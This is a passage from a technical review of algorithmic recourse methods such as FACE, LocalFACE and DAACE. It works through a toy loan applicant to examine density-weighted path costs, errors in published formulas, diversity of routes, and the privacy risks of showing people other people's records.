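| Q to D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.69 |

The three steps to D cost 2.68 in total, less than a third of the cost of the jump to B, even though the route is 70% longer. B was always the better answer under the formula in the first section, which did not include density.

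A weight meant to favor dense routes can easily be written backwards. *FACEGroup* (2024), a method for checking whether groups have equal access to recourse, prints a weight that multiplies the cost of a change by the density at its midpoint. One of Small and colleagues' two printed weights multiplies length by average density. Taken literally, both penalize dense routes. In the toy case, multiplying length by midpoint density gives 0.02 for the jump and 1.57 for the path, so a search would choose the jump.

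Leaving out the weights can have the same effect. *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs* (Alamgir and von Luxburg, 2012) proves that if we link each record to its nearest neighbours and measure a route by its number of links, the shortest routes favour sparse regions. Links are longer where records are far apart, so crossing a sparse region takes fewer of them.

### Gaps between the points that the builder checks

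Suppose a segment of length 2 has a density of 0.5 at both ends and almost zero in the middle. Scoring only the two ends would miss the gap. The midpoint formula would detect it, but can miss others. For example, suppose the density is 0.5 everywhere except in two stretches, each 0.3 long and centred a quarter and three-quarters of the way along, where it drops to 0.001. The midpoint formula gives 2 × 0.693 = 1.39, while the full integral is 1.4 × 0.693 + 0.6 × 6.908 = 5.12.

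Small and colleagues offer two ways to check more of the segment. The first samples points along it and requires their average density to exceed a threshold. In this example the average is 0.35, so the segment would pass a threshold of 0.3 despite the two gaps. The second is stricter and requires the density at every point on the segment to exceed the threshold, so this segment would fail. Once a segment passes the stricter rule, its cost is its length, so a route that barely passes has the same cost as an equally long one through the densest part of the data.

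Software can test only a finite number of points, so even the strict rule can miss a gap narrower than the space between them. A kernel density estimate changes little over distances much shorter than the width of its bumps, so a builder who spaces the test points that closely is unlikely to miss a large drop. Testing more points will not reveal a gap that the bumps themselves have smoothed over.

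### The scale of the density changes the answer

The comparison between 9.21 and 2.68 depends on setting the highest density to 1. If we divide every density by a constant c, −ln(p) rises by ln(c) everywhere, which adds ln(c) to the cost of each unit of length. The costs become:

- jump to B: 9.21 + 2 ln(c)
- path to D: 2.68 + 3.414 ln(c)

Dividing the densities by a larger number c raises the path's cost faster than the jump's because the path is longer. The two costs are equal when ln(c) = 6.53 / 1.414 = 4.62, or c ≈ 101, and the jump has the lower cost for any larger c. With c = 1,000, the jump's cost is 23.03 and the path's is 26.27, even though the records haven't changed and B is still fifty times sparser at its midpoint than the first step of the path.

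A change of units alone can cause this. Suppose the densities in the table are raw values instead of shares of a maximum, and the builder switches both features to units a twelfth as large, such as from years to months. All lengths grow by a factor of 12, which doesn't affect the comparison, but densities fall by a factor of 12² = 144, which gives the jump the lower cost. Scaling the maximum density to 1 protects against changes of units, but it makes every cost depend on the highest density in the data. If the lender adds records that form a new cluster 150 times as dense as the old maximum, the applicant's advice switches to B, even though the data near her haven't changed.

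The same arithmetic can disadvantage small groups. Suppose a group's members have the same pattern of training and income as the majority, and their routes must stay within the group because membership cannot change. If the group makes up less than about 1% of the records, its densities are more than 101 times lower than the majority's. Its members would then be advised to jump to B, while everyone else would be advised to follow the path to D.

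Densities can also be too high for −ln(p), which is negative when p exceeds 1. A density can exceed 1 because it is a probability per unit of feature space. If all records were spread evenly over a square 0.1 wide, the density there would be 100. Multiplying the toy densities by 10 gives a midpoint density of 5 between A and P, and the step's weight becomes −1.61. Dijkstra's algorithm, the usual way to find the path with the lowest total weight through a network, cannot handle negative weights. It treats a state's total as final once that total is the lowest among the states left to visit, which is correct only if no later step can reduce it. If steps can go both ways, there is no lowest total, since moving back and forth between A and P reduces it each time. Poyiadzi and colleagues avoid the problem in theory by assuming an estimator that returns values between 0 and 1, but an ordinary kernel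 density estimate doesn't guarantee this. Setting negative weights to zero isn't a good repair either, because steps through dense regions would add nothing to the total and the search could include any number of pointless ones.

### Weights that avoid the problem

Sorrenson, Behrend-Uriarte and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Distances from Data with Normalizing Flows and Score Matching*, study weights of the form 1/p^β, where p is the density and β sets how strongly it affects a route's weighted length. These weights are always positive. Dividing every density by c multiplies every route's weighted length by c^β, so the ranking stays the same. With β = 1, the toy jump has a weighted length of 200 and the path 7.54. With β = 0.5, the lengths are 20 and 5.06. The builder still has to choose β, and below about 0.14 the jump has the smaller weighted length.

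Sorrenson and colleagues found that β = 1, a common choice, works badly when there are many features. In a bell-shaped distribution with D features, a typical point is about √D from the centre, where the density is far below its peak. The shortest density-weighted route between two such points then detours sharply towards the centre and back out. In recourse, this would send people with quite different circumstances through something close to the average profile. Setting β = 1/D makes the routes behave as they do in two dimensions.

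A route can also be scored without estimating density, by raising the length of each hop between records to a power and adding the results. With a power of 3, one hop of length 2 adds 8 to the total, while two hops of length 1 together add 2. *Balancing Geometry and Density* (2020) explains that as the power rises, the longest hops dominate the total, so the routes with the lowest totals avoid gaps. This is easy to program, but Sorrenson and colleagues found that such routes approach the true optimal route extremely slowly as the sample grows, even for a simple bell-shaped distribution with two features. They got accurate results with far fewer records by taking the density from a normalizing flow.

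### Distances based on causes

So far, length has treated a change in training and a change in income as unrelated. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Manifolds Entailed by Structural Causal Models*, replace it with a distance that takes account of causes. A structural causal model is a set of equations saying how each feature is produced from its causes, plus a background term for everything else about the person. In the toy case, suppose that

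income = 0.5 × training + background

The applicant's background term is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at A, and it would have to be 2.5 at B and 1.5 at D. Measured in training and income, B is 2 units from A and D is 2.83 units away. Measured in training and background, B is still 2 units away but D is only 2.24, because D's extra training accounts for part of its higher income. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues caution that this second distance is meaningful only if the background terms themselves are meaningful.

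The method then gives sparse regions more weight by multiplying lengths by (αp + β)^(−1/d), where d is the number of features and α and β are positive constants (this β is not the exponent above). The multiplier is always positive and never exceeds β^(−1/d), so even a route through an empty region has a finite weighted length. The method looks for the end point with the shortest weighted route from the person, either by varying the background terms or by setting some features directly and using the equations to calculate the effects on the rest.

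They tested this on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. For recourse, the comparison was with an earlier causal method that minimises only the size of the recommended change. To check the results without relying on the causal model, they also measured each route with a separate kernel density estimate:

| Data and classifier | Earlier method: route length | New method: route length | Earlier method: size of change | New method: size of change |
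|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear | 2.68 | 1.09 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Adult, neural network | 3.47 | 1.13 | 1.84 | 1.91 |
| COMPAS, linear | 1.33 | 1.17 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 1.37 | 1.22 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

These figures are for the version that measures distance in the observed features. People would have to change slightly more, but their routes would stay closer to the data, much closer in the Adult dataset and somewhat closer in COMPAS. The test allowed changes only to numerical features. It assumed that the causal graph was correct, that no hidden factor affects two features at once, and that background terms are simply added to the effects of the causes. It also treated a short route through dense data as the goal, so it cannot show that people can follow such routes.

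### Does density show that a step is feasible?

Poyiadzi and colleagues treat low density as a lack of precedents. But as noted in the first section, records of people at P, Q and D don't show that anyone moved between them. Everyone at Q may have trained at eighteen and never passed through A. Asemota and Hooker point out that density helps to establish that a counterfactual could be some person, but recourse requires a state that this particular person could reach.

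Density also doesn't account for direction. The cost of going from D back to A is 2.68, the same as from A to D, although nobody can give up training they already have. The rules in A(x) have to specify which directions are allowed.

The number of people in a state at any time depends on how many arrive and how long they stay. If 1,200 people a year take a course that lasts a month, about 100 are on it at any time. If 100 people a year enter a dead-end job and stay for 20 years, about 2,000 are in it. Measured by density, a route through the job would look better supported, though far more people pass through the course.

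Sparse regions can also reflect past exclusion. If employers used to refuse to promote women to a certain grade, few women in the records will have that grade's income. A density-weighted search would then steer women away from the grade even after the employers changed their policy. The records would look the same if the grade required a licence that few women hold, but in that case steering them away would be correct.

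Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues defend density as a guide in such settings. They argue that social and economic data are a snapshot of a process in which people regularly change jobs and make other decisions that alter their features. A change that would take someone to a state with almost no density is therefore probably not realistic. This argument is persuasive for empty states, because if many untrained people could reach an income of 3, some of them should already be at B. It is much weaker for crowded states, since people can arrive at the same place from many different starting points. When a lender has no histories, density is a reasonable way to flag doubtful routes for review, as long as someone checks whether the gap could arise because people stay in that state only briefly, the group is small, or people were excluded in the past. Density shouldn't be the only reason for telling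 an applicant that a route is open to her.

### What records over time would add

With at least two observations of each person, a builder can compare a proposed change with changes that people have actually made. Asemota and Hooker subtract each person's earlier features from their later ones to get a list of observed changes Dᵢ. They score a move from x to e by its average distance from the s most similar changes on the list:

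L(x, e) = average of ‖(e − x) − Dᵢ‖ over the s closest changes

Each feature is also divided by how much it typically changes over time, so altering a feature that rarely changes gives a high score. In the toy case, suppose the list of observed changes contains only (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and s is 1. Each step of the path to D matches an observed change exactly and scores 0. The jump to B is (0, 2), which is 1 away from the nearest observed change.

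The score is based on how people's features changed, regardless of where they started. Two raises of (0, 1) would take the applicant from A to B with a score of 0 each time, even if everyone who got such a raise had a training level of 3. Asemota and Hooker leave intermediate steps and a version that accounts for the person's current features to future work. These are probably the most important extensions for recourse paths.

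They tested the score on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, using changes in patients' measurements over their first four hours in hospital. The model predicted acute respiratory failure from 1,350 features, and DiCE generated ten counterfactuals for each of 229 patients. A counterfactual counted as plausible if its score was no higher than that of a change seen once. When DiCE could change any feature, 74% of the counterfactuals altered something that had never changed in the data, and about half altered a fixed feature such as religion or hospital ward. Fewer than a third of patients received a plausible counterfactual. When DiCE could change only vital signs, every counterfactual was plausible, but only 120 of the 229 patients received any.

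In a second test, Asemota and Hooker used the score to generate counterfactuals for people in the Adult dataset who were predicted to earn less than $50,000. None of these counterfactuals changed a fixed feature such as race or nationality, whereas 84% of those from a standard search did. However, only 53% got the favourable prediction, compared with 93% from the standard search. Adult has no histories, so Asemota and Hooker simulated them, and the simulation never changed fixed features. The test therefore shows that the score can enforce a pattern in the histories, but not how well it would work with real histories.

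Real histories have limits too. Asemota and Hooker point out that an observed change may not have been intentional, so it may not be something a person can choose to do. The people a lender observes twice may also be unusual, since many refused applicants never come back. Conditions can change between the advice and the next application. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that trends can make recommendations invalid by the time people have carried them out, and that using a model of change fitted to past data makes recommendations more reliable. The toy applicant needs a year to gain two units of training, so the most useful records would show where people who started near A were a year later, including those who trained and saw no rise in income.

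## Finding a route through recorded cases

A lender that hasn't tracked applicants over time can still search for a path through a snapshot of past applicants. FACE, an algorithm by Poyiadzi and colleagues, treats each record as a possible stop. It links records that are close together and looks for the chain of links with the lowest total weight from the applicant to someone the model approves.

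### How FACE works

1. Make every record a point in a graph.
2. Link two records if the distance between them is at most a limit, ε.
3. Delete any link that breaks a rule about permitted changes.
4. Give each remaining link a weight, which is its length multiplied by a penalty for low density at its midpoint.
5. Mark a record as a target if the model's confidence in approving it is at least t_p and the density there is at least t_d.
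6. Run Dijkstra's algorithm from the applicant and return the target with the lowest total weight, along with the route to it.

A new applicant isn't in the training data, so the builder has to add her to the graph and link her to her neighbours first.

For the third step, Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest storing a base graph that follows the rules that apply to everyone, for example with no links between records of people of different sexes. The software can then delete more links for each applicant, such as those that would require a divorce she doesn't want. Changes that can happen in only one direction need directed links, because a person can go from age 30 to 31 but not back. Deleting links cannot enforce a rule about the whole path, such as a maximum of three steps, because Dijkstra's algorithm keeps only the path with the lowest total weight to each record. To enforce a maximum, the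 builder can copy each record once for each possible number of steps taken so far.

The confidence threshold is meant to protect the applicant as well as the lender. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that an applicant who reaches a state where the model is unsure may get the loan and then default on it. The threshold can also make the advice much more demanding. Suppose the toy model's probability of approval follows a standard logistic curve and is 0.5 at an income of 3. A threshold of 0.75 would then rule out both B and D, and the applicant would need an income of about 4.1.

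The printed pseudocode appears to garble the condition for leaving out a link. It omits a link if the distance exceeds ε *and* the rule function returns True, which elsewhere in the paper means that the change is permitted. Taken literally, this gives the wrong result for every forbidden change:

| Pair of records | Correct result | Result of the printed condition |
|---|---|---|
| Close, change permitted | link | link |
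| Close, change forbidden | no link | link |
| Far apart, change permitted | no link | no link |
| Far apart, change forbidden | no link | link |

The condition should omit a link if the distance exceeds ε *or* the change is forbidden. Reading True as "forbidden" doesn't fix the condition as written, because it would then link distant pairs whenever the change is permitted.

The pseudocode also gives missing links a weight of zero. Some software might treat that zero as an ordinary weight, which would let a route use any missing link without adding to its total, while software that treats zero as "no link" would drop the links between people with identical records, since the distance between them is also zero. It is safer to store only the links that exist.

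### Running the search on the toy applicant

Take the five toy points as the records, with the midpoint densities and −ln(p) weights from the previous section. The distance limit determines which links exist:

| Distance limit | Links | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A–P, P–Q, Q–D, A–B, B–D | path to D through P and Q, cost 2.68 |
| 1.5 | A–P, P–Q, Q–D | the same path; B has no links |
| 1 | A–P, Q–D | no path |

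With a limit of 2, the search starts at A, where the step to P has a weight of 0.69 and the step to B 9.21. It moves to P, then reaches Q at a total weight of 1.99. Q has the lowest total of any unvisited record, so the search continues from there to D, at 2.68. The model approves D, and every other route already has a higher total, so the search can stop. The direct jump from A to B was also allowed, but its weight alone exceeds the total for the route to D.

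Poyiadzi and colleagues say that the running time grows with the number of targets. However, a single search from the applicant is enough, because it visits records in order of their distance along the graph and the first target it reaches is the best one. Building the graph can take longer than searching it, because the pseudocode compares every pair of records, which is about 50 million pairs for 10,000 people. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest using a sample of the records, at some loss of accuracy. The loss can be serious when few records support a route. If P and Q are single records and the software keeps a random half of the data, it will keep both only about a quarter of the time.

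### Choosing the distance limit

The smallest limit that gives the applicant a path is 1.414, the length of the link from P to Q. For limits between 1.414 and 2, the stepwise path is the only one. At about 2.24, links from A to Q and from P to D appear, so the search could skip a stop, and the only check on the longer jump would be the density at its midpoint.

Poyiadzi and colleagues start with restrictive settings and relax them until a counterfactual appears. If a lender does this separately for each applicant, people in sparse regions will get the largest jumps, with the least evidence that anyone can make them. It is better to base the limit on how much a person can change in the time one step represents, such as six months. A single distance also combines all the features, so a limit of 1.5 would let income rise by 1.5 in one step if training stayed the same. The builder therefore still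 needs rules that limit each feature separately.

At a limit of 1, the graph breaks into three pieces: A with P, Q with D, and B alone. The search finds no path, even though the applicant can reach D in three permitted steps. A disconnected graph therefore doesn't prove that someone has no recourse. The limit may be too tight, the sample may lack people in between, or there may be a real barrier.

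To find the cause, the builder can raise the limit until a path appears and examine the link that completed it. Here it is the link from P to Q, where training and income each rise by 1. If people can make that change in one step, the limit was too tight. If no limit produces a path, no chain of permitted steps through the recorded cases leads to approval. The applicant could still have recourse through states that are not in the records, so only a complete list of reachable states can show whether recourse exists.

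### Three ways to weight the links

Poyiadzi and colleagues describe three versions of the graph. In the table, ℓ is the length of a link, N is the number of records, d is the number of features, η_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and f is the penalty for low density.

| Version | Records it links | Printed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | pairs within ε | f(density at the midpoint) × ℓ |
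| k nearest neighbours | each record and its k nearest | f(k / (N η_d ℓ)) × ℓ |
| Distance threshold | pairs within ε | f(ε^d / ℓ) × ℓ |

The second and third versions use a link's length to indicate how crowded the area is, instead of estimating density directly. If k of the N records lie within a distance ℓ of someone, the density there is roughly the share of records, k/N, divided by the volume of a ball of radius ℓ, η_d ℓ^d. The printed neighbour weight leaves out the exponent d on ℓ. With ten features, doubling a link's length should divide the implied density by 1,024, but the printed formula only halves it.

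The neighbour weight, with its exponent, comes from Alamgir and von Luxburg's *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs*. Poyiadzi and colleagues credit these density-free weights to Sajama and Orlitsky's *Estimating and Computing Density Based Distance Metrics* (2005), but Sajama and Orlitsky estimated density with kernels and then computed shortest paths on a graph of the samples. Alamgir and von Luxburg credit them only with the kernel version.

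Restoring the exponent doesn't fully fix the neighbour weight. Alamgir and von Luxburg's proof applies when f rises with density, but recourse requires an f that falls, and they could not prove a similar result for that case. When f rises, the routes with the lowest total weight use the longest links available, whose lengths reflect the density. These routes use many short links when f falls, and two records can be close together by chance even in a sparse region.

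Sorrenson and colleagues tested related weights on data with two features, estimating density from each record's distance to its nearest neighbour. They tried four ways of combining the estimates at the two ends of a link. With all four, route lengths converged poorly to the correct values as the sample grew, but they converged quickly when the same weights used the true density.

A more basic problem with the distance-threshold weight is that it can be negative when f is −ln, the function Poyiadzi and colleagues used, and Dijkstra's algorithm cannot handle negative weights. In the toy case with a limit of 2, ε^d/ℓ is 4/ℓ, which is at least 2 for every permitted link, so all the weights are negative (the link from A to P has a weight of −1.39). Adding the missing exponent doesn't fix this, because (ε/ℓ)^d is never below 1 for a permitted link, so no link could have a positive weight at any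 limit. The kernel version is the safest of the three, provided the builder also prevents negative weights there.

Whichever weights the builder uses, the rule for linking records affects who gets a path. A distance limit can leave an isolated person with no links, while a nearest-neighbour graph links everyone to somebody, however far away. In the toy case with k = 1, A and P are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are Q and D. B is equally far from A and D. If the software breaks the tie in favour of A, B becomes the only approved record the applicant can reach. With k = 2, the links are the same as with a distance limit of 2, and the search finds D again.

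Using few neighbours therefore doesn't guarantee small steps. It can also split a large graph into pieces, because k has to exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of records (about 9 for 10,000 people) to keep the graph connected. When Poyiadzi and colleagues tested this version, they combined k with a distance limit, which rules out the longest links.

### What the original experiments tested

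Poyiadzi and colleagues first ran FACE on a small synthetic dataset with a neural network as the classifier. They required a confidence of at least 0.75 and plotted the five shortest paths under increasingly loose settings. With the nearest-neighbour graph, k = 2 and a distance limit of 0.25 gave no counterfactual, k = 4 and a limit of 0.35 gave one they called good, and k = 10 and a limit of 0.80 gave one they called bad. The other two versions followed the same pattern. The results were sensitive to the settings, but they judged "good" and "bad" by where the paths ran on the plot.

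The second test used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Poyiadzi and colleagues searched for routes from two images of a zero to an eight, with k = 50. Each route passed through a series of gradually changing zeros before reaching an eight. This shows that the search can find a smooth sequence among images with hundreds of pixels, but it doesn't test recourse, because nobody has to turn one image into another by their own actions. No applicants or patients took part in the experiments, and nobody tried to follow a path.

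### Searching only nearby records

FACE needs the whole dataset before it can start, whereas LocalFACE, from Small and colleagues, looks up records only as it needs them. LocalFACE works in three stages, called explore, exploit and enhance.

*Explore* looks for an end point. From the current point x, it finds the k nearest records and gives each record xᵢ the score

f(xᵢ) / (1 + ‖xᵢ − x‖)

where f is the model's predicted probability of the favourable decision. It then moves to

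x + ½ [(x_best − x) + b]

where x_best is the record with the highest score and b is the average of the last few steps, which keeps the search moving in a consistent direction. It repeats this until the model approves. The new point doesn't have to be a real record, but every point on the line to it must be within ε of one.

Small and colleagues enforce this last condition by limiting the angle between the planned step and the direction to a nearby record. Their printed condition is that the cosine of this angle must be at least ½(1 + d/ε), where d is here the distance between the two records the step relies on. No angle can satisfy this when d is greater than ε, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Geometrically, the cosine only needs to be at least d/(2ε).

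The score in this stage doesn't include density, and in the toy case this leads the applicant to B. Suppose the two nearest records to A are P and B. The model refuses P, which scores 0, and approves B, which scores 1/3. The first move takes the applicant to (1, 2), halfway to B. If b equals that first step, the second move takes her exactly to B. The rule about staying near records allows both moves if ε is greater than 1, since no point on the line is more than 1 away from A or B.

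*Exploit* builds a small graph between the person and the end point. At each stop it chooses the neighbour with the highest value of

(1 + cos θ)/2 × average density along the line to that neighbour

where θ is the angle between the direction to the neighbour and the direction to the end point. If the builder supplies D as the end point, P and B are both 45 degrees off course from A, so the first factor is 0.85 for each. Using the midpoint densities, P scores 0.43 and B scores 0.009, so the graph grows towards P. *Enhance* then runs Dijkstra's algorithm on this small graph.

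The enhance stage can weight links by the strict or the averaged rule from the previous section. The printed averaged weight multiplies length by average density, so it favours the sparsest links that pass the density threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a link of length 1 has a weight of 0.12 if its average density is 0.12 and 0.5 if its average density is 0.5. The threshold limits this problem, because it would still exclude the jump to B. A builder should check the weight in the published code by running it on two equally long routes, one dense and one sparse. The formula in the journal version, which Small and colleagues published in November 2025, is also worth checking.

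### The intensive-care study

Small and colleagues applied LocalFACE to a model that predicts whether patients are ready to leave intensive care. The model was a random forest trained on records from a hospital in Bristol and from MIMIC-III. LocalFACE looked up 50 neighbours per query and found a path for all 2,806 patients in the test set, taking 0.453 seconds on average.

The speed is useful, but the success rate is less impressive because the rules on what could change were loose. Sex was fixed, but age could vary by about 25 years in either direction and length of stay by about 11.7 days. The study also reported no comparison with FACE or any other method.

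Some of the paths make clinical sense. For one patient who had a high temperature and needed a ventilator, the path lowered the temperature and took the patient off the ventilator. Another is harder to accept. The model had classified a patient as not ready for discharge, although a consultant had discharged the patient successfully. The path took the patient off the ventilator, put the breathing tube back in at step 6 and later removed it again. It also shortened the time the patient had already spent in intensive care.

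Small and colleagues note that doctors sometimes have to reintubate patients, and that the model's readiness score fell at that step, as it should. They accept that nobody can shorten a past stay, but suggest that the change could prompt a clinician to ask whether the same patient would seem ready on day 3.

This defence is reasonable if the path is only a way to examine the model, but the path would be dangerous as a treatment plan. The stops come from different patients' records, and the search probably passed near a patient who was on a ventilator. A rule that length of stay can only increase would prevent the other mistake, but Small and colleagues use an undirected graph, so any link that lets the stay grow also lets it shrink. With directed links and stricter rules, LocalFACE might no longer find a path for everyone. Small and colleagues left an evaluation with intensive-care clinicians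 to future work.

### Offering several different routes

The few shortest paths in a graph are often almost the same, so an applicant who cannot follow one may be unable to follow any. Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen (2023), in *Feasible Recourse Plan via Diverse Interpolation*, first choose several different approved records, which they call prototypes, then find the shortest path to each.

They measure how different two prototypes are by the directions in which they lie from the applicant. The cosine of the angle between the directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. One of their methods chooses the set of prototypes that minimises

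ϑ × (sum of the cosines over all pairs) + (1 − ϑ) × (sum of the distances from the applicant)

The sum of cosines counts each pair in both orders and includes each prototype paired with itself. The weight ϑ sets how much diversity counts relative to distance. The other method builds a matrix from the cosines and a measure of closeness, then looks for the set of prototypes that gives the largest determinant. When only diversity counts, the determinant for two prototypes at an angle θ to each other is 1 − cos² θ, which is zero if they lie in the same direction.

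A preference for diversity can bring B back into the selection. Suppose another approved record, E, lies just beyond D in the same direction from A and has a cost of 2.9. The sum of cosines is 4 for D and E but 3.41 for D and B, so D and B are the more diverse pair. With straight-line distances, B is also nearer than E, so the first method prefers D and B at every value of ϑ. With the density-weighted costs from the graph, B has a cost of 9.21, and the method prefers D and B only if ϑ is above about 0.915. Nguyen and colleagues used shortest-path distances when they compared their methods with FACE, but whether this keeps B out depends on how the graph weights its links. A density threshold for prototypes would be more direct.

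The comparison used four financial datasets. A lower similarity score means that the routes lead in more varied directions:

| Dataset | Path cost: FACE | Path cost: determinant | Path cost: sum | Similarity: FACE | Similarity: determinant | Similarity: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 2.18 | 0.20 | −0.13 |
| Small business loans | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 2.08 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
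| Bank | 1.29 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.42 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Adult | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.66 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

All the paths ended in approval. The new methods' paths were much more diverse, but their path costs ranged from 18% higher than FACE's to more than double. Nguyen and colleagues note that the added diversity is expected, since their methods optimise for it and FACE doesn't.

The score compares only where the paths end. Three paths to very different people could all begin with the same expensive course, and an applicant who cannot afford it could not follow any of them. A builder who wants to offer real alternatives should also compare the first steps.

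### Showing people other people's records

Every stop on a FACE path is a real person's record. If the applicant in the toy example sees the exact values at P, Q and D, she learns three people's training and income. If the records included more features, she might recognise one of these people from their age, occupation and neighbourhood, and then learn their income or debts. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, call this an explanation linkage attack. It can occur when a method uses real cases as counterfactuals, and a path can reveal several people's records at once.

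Goethals and colleagues propose *k*-anonymity as a remedy, which means making each published profile vague enough to fit at least k people. The vaguer profile can include people whom the model refuses, as it does when Q and D are merged into "training 3, income 2 to 3". In the experiments in *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), *k*-anonymity usually protected sensitive attributes better but greatly reduced the validity of the explanations. A builder who shows ranges should therefore check that the model approves the entire final range.

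Advice can reveal information even if it never shows a real record. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular person was in the training data, which could reveal, for example, that the person once applied for a loan. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) presents attacks that use the distance between a person and their counterfactual, and reports significant leakage on real and synthetic data.

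Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that an attacker may need only a collection of released counterfactuals and a small sample from the same population, with no access to the model. The table gives results for the smallest and largest of their four datasets. An attack score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

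| How the method makes a counterfactual | Exact matches in training data, COMPAS | Attack score, COMPAS | Exact matches in training data, ACS income | Attack score, ACS income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a training record (DiCE, tree version) | 3.45 | 0.624 | 1.01 | 0.510 |
| Borrows values from a training record (NICE) | 3.02 | 0.615 | 0.11 | 0.511 |
| Changes the person's own values (DiCE, gradient version) | 0.00 | 0.602 | 0.00 | 0.505 |
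| Changes the person's own values (Wachter and colleagues' formula) | 0.00 | 0.694 | 0.00 | 0.513 |

The match counts are averages per counterfactual and can exceed 1 because several people may have identical values. Babaei and colleagues conclude that methods using real records are more vulnerable. The results on a third dataset, heloc, support this, with scores of 0.534 and 0.515 for the methods that use records and 0.491 and 0.495 for the others. On COMPAS, however, a method that copies no records had the highest score. Attacks on the two larger datasets did little better than guessing.

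Low attack scores do not make it safe to show real records. The test measures how well an attacker can classify a mixed group of people, most of whose records may never appear in any advice. A person whose record does appear has lost some privacy, however poorly the attack classifies everyone else. Babaei and colleagues tested single counterfactuals, whereas a lender that gives out whole paths would release records faster.

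LocalFACE reduces how much data the software reads. The paths for three of the intensive-care patients used between 1.27% and 5.18% of the training data. This helps if a hospital wants to limit what an outside tool can access, but the stops in the final graph are still patients' records, so the method doesn't protect the people whose values appear on the path.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding random noise to every record, which can satisfy a form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about any one person. They left the amount of noise to future work. A little noise could remove the applicant's only path, because the link from P to Q is less than 0.09 below the distance limit of 1.5. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) describes a method that gives people a direction computed from many records and adds noise to that direction instead of to each record.

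A lender that keeps the graph search can use the records internally and show the applicant only the actions, since she doesn't need the exact profile of the person at Q. She needs to know that she should finish a course, look for a better-paid job and then seek a raise, and what income the model requires.

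## Finding a route through a learned model of the data

A graph search can stop only at states that appear in the records. If the toy lender had no record near P, FACE would need a longer jump or find no path to D, even if the applicant could easily pass through P. A builder can avoid this by fitting a model to the records and searching the model instead. Some methods plan a route in the original features over a learned density. Others move through a latent space and translate each position back into features. Both can produce states that appear in no record, which lets them bridge small gaps in the data, but they can also produce states that nobody could occupy.

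### Planning over a learned density

Valero-Leal and colleagues' method, DAACE (data-agnostic actionable counterfactual explanations), borrows from path planning in robotics, where a robot must reach a target without hitting obstacles. In DAACE, the obstacles are regions where data is sparse. The method uses the records only to fit a density model, which can be a normalizing flow or a Bayesian network. The Bayesian network version is called BayesACE.

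A DAACE path consists of straight segments joined at bends. The builder sets the number of bends, v, and the search finds the positions of the bends and the endpoint. With n features, the search must find n(v + 1) numbers. The toy path to D has bends at P and Q, so the search would find six numbers: (2, 1) for P, (3, 2) for Q and (3, 3) for D.

The cost of a path is the integral of −log(p) along its whole length, and a setting called the penalty makes sparse regions more expensive still. As in FACE, the end point must also reach a minimum density and a minimum probability of the favourable class. (The printed density condition has the wrong sign. It requires −log(p) to exceed the threshold, which would admit sparse end points and exclude dense ones.)

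Bends can go anywhere, so there is no finite graph for Dijkstra's algorithm to search. DAACE uses a genetic algorithm instead:

1. Draw 100 end points that meet both thresholds, and place the bends between the person and each end point.
2. Combine pairs of paths and make random changes to the results.
3. Keep the paths with the lowest costs.
4. Repeat for up to 1,000 rounds, stopping early if 20 rounds bring no significant improvement.

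This usually finds a good path, but nothing guarantees that it is the best one.

A bend is only a change of direction, so a builder should not present the bends as steps. One segment could raise the applicant's income by 2, which would break the rule that income can rise by at most 1 per step. The search is also constrained only by the two thresholds, so it could lower someone's age. A builder would need to add the rules in A(x), divide each segment into steps and check every step.

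### How DAACE compared with FACE

Valero-Leal and colleagues fitted kernel density estimates to 15 real datasets and drew new records from these estimates, so that they could judge paths against a known density. The resulting datasets had 4 to 54 features and 15,000 to 50,000 records. Each algorithm produced 360 counterfactuals per dataset, or 5,400 in total, under various penalties and thresholds.

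DAACE with a normalizing flow found paths with significantly lower density-weighted length than FACE did, even when FACE used the true density and DAACE had only its own estimate. One bend was usually enough, though a straight line worked at the lowest penalty and DAACE sometimes needed two bends at higher penalties.

BayesACE did better than FACE at the lowest penalty, but not at high ones. Its Bayesian network can represent only linear relations between continuous features, with bell-shaped variation around them. If the data follow a curve, the network puts density in the wrong places, and a high penalty makes those errors matter more.

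The comparison favoured DAACE in several ways. DAACE directly minimises the quantity that Valero-Leal and colleagues used to judge it, and they kept its best result from runs with zero to three bends. FACE had only 1,000 randomly chosen records to use as stops, which is between 2% and 7% of each dataset. With 54 features, 1,000 records are so far apart that any route between them will probably zigzag. The version of FACE that used the learned flow may have had a further handicap, because Valero-Leal and colleagues describe the weight of its links as −log(p) at the midpoint, with no mention of length. Every record was linked to every other, so such a weight would let routes include long jumps with no penalty for their length.

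Valero-Leal and colleagues considered 1,000 records reasonable for the number of features. DAACE took longer than FACE to find each counterfactual, but less time than the density-based versions of FACE when they included the time to build the graph. They justify including it by estimating that a graph of 100,000 records would need nearly 80 gigabytes, so a lender may not be able to keep it in memory. That estimate assumes links between all pairs of records, and a graph that links each record to 50 neighbours would need far less. The test shows that DAACE can beat a small FACE graph on density-weighted length. It doesn't show how DAACE would compare with a well-built graph of all the records, or whether people could follow either kind of path.

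### The county study

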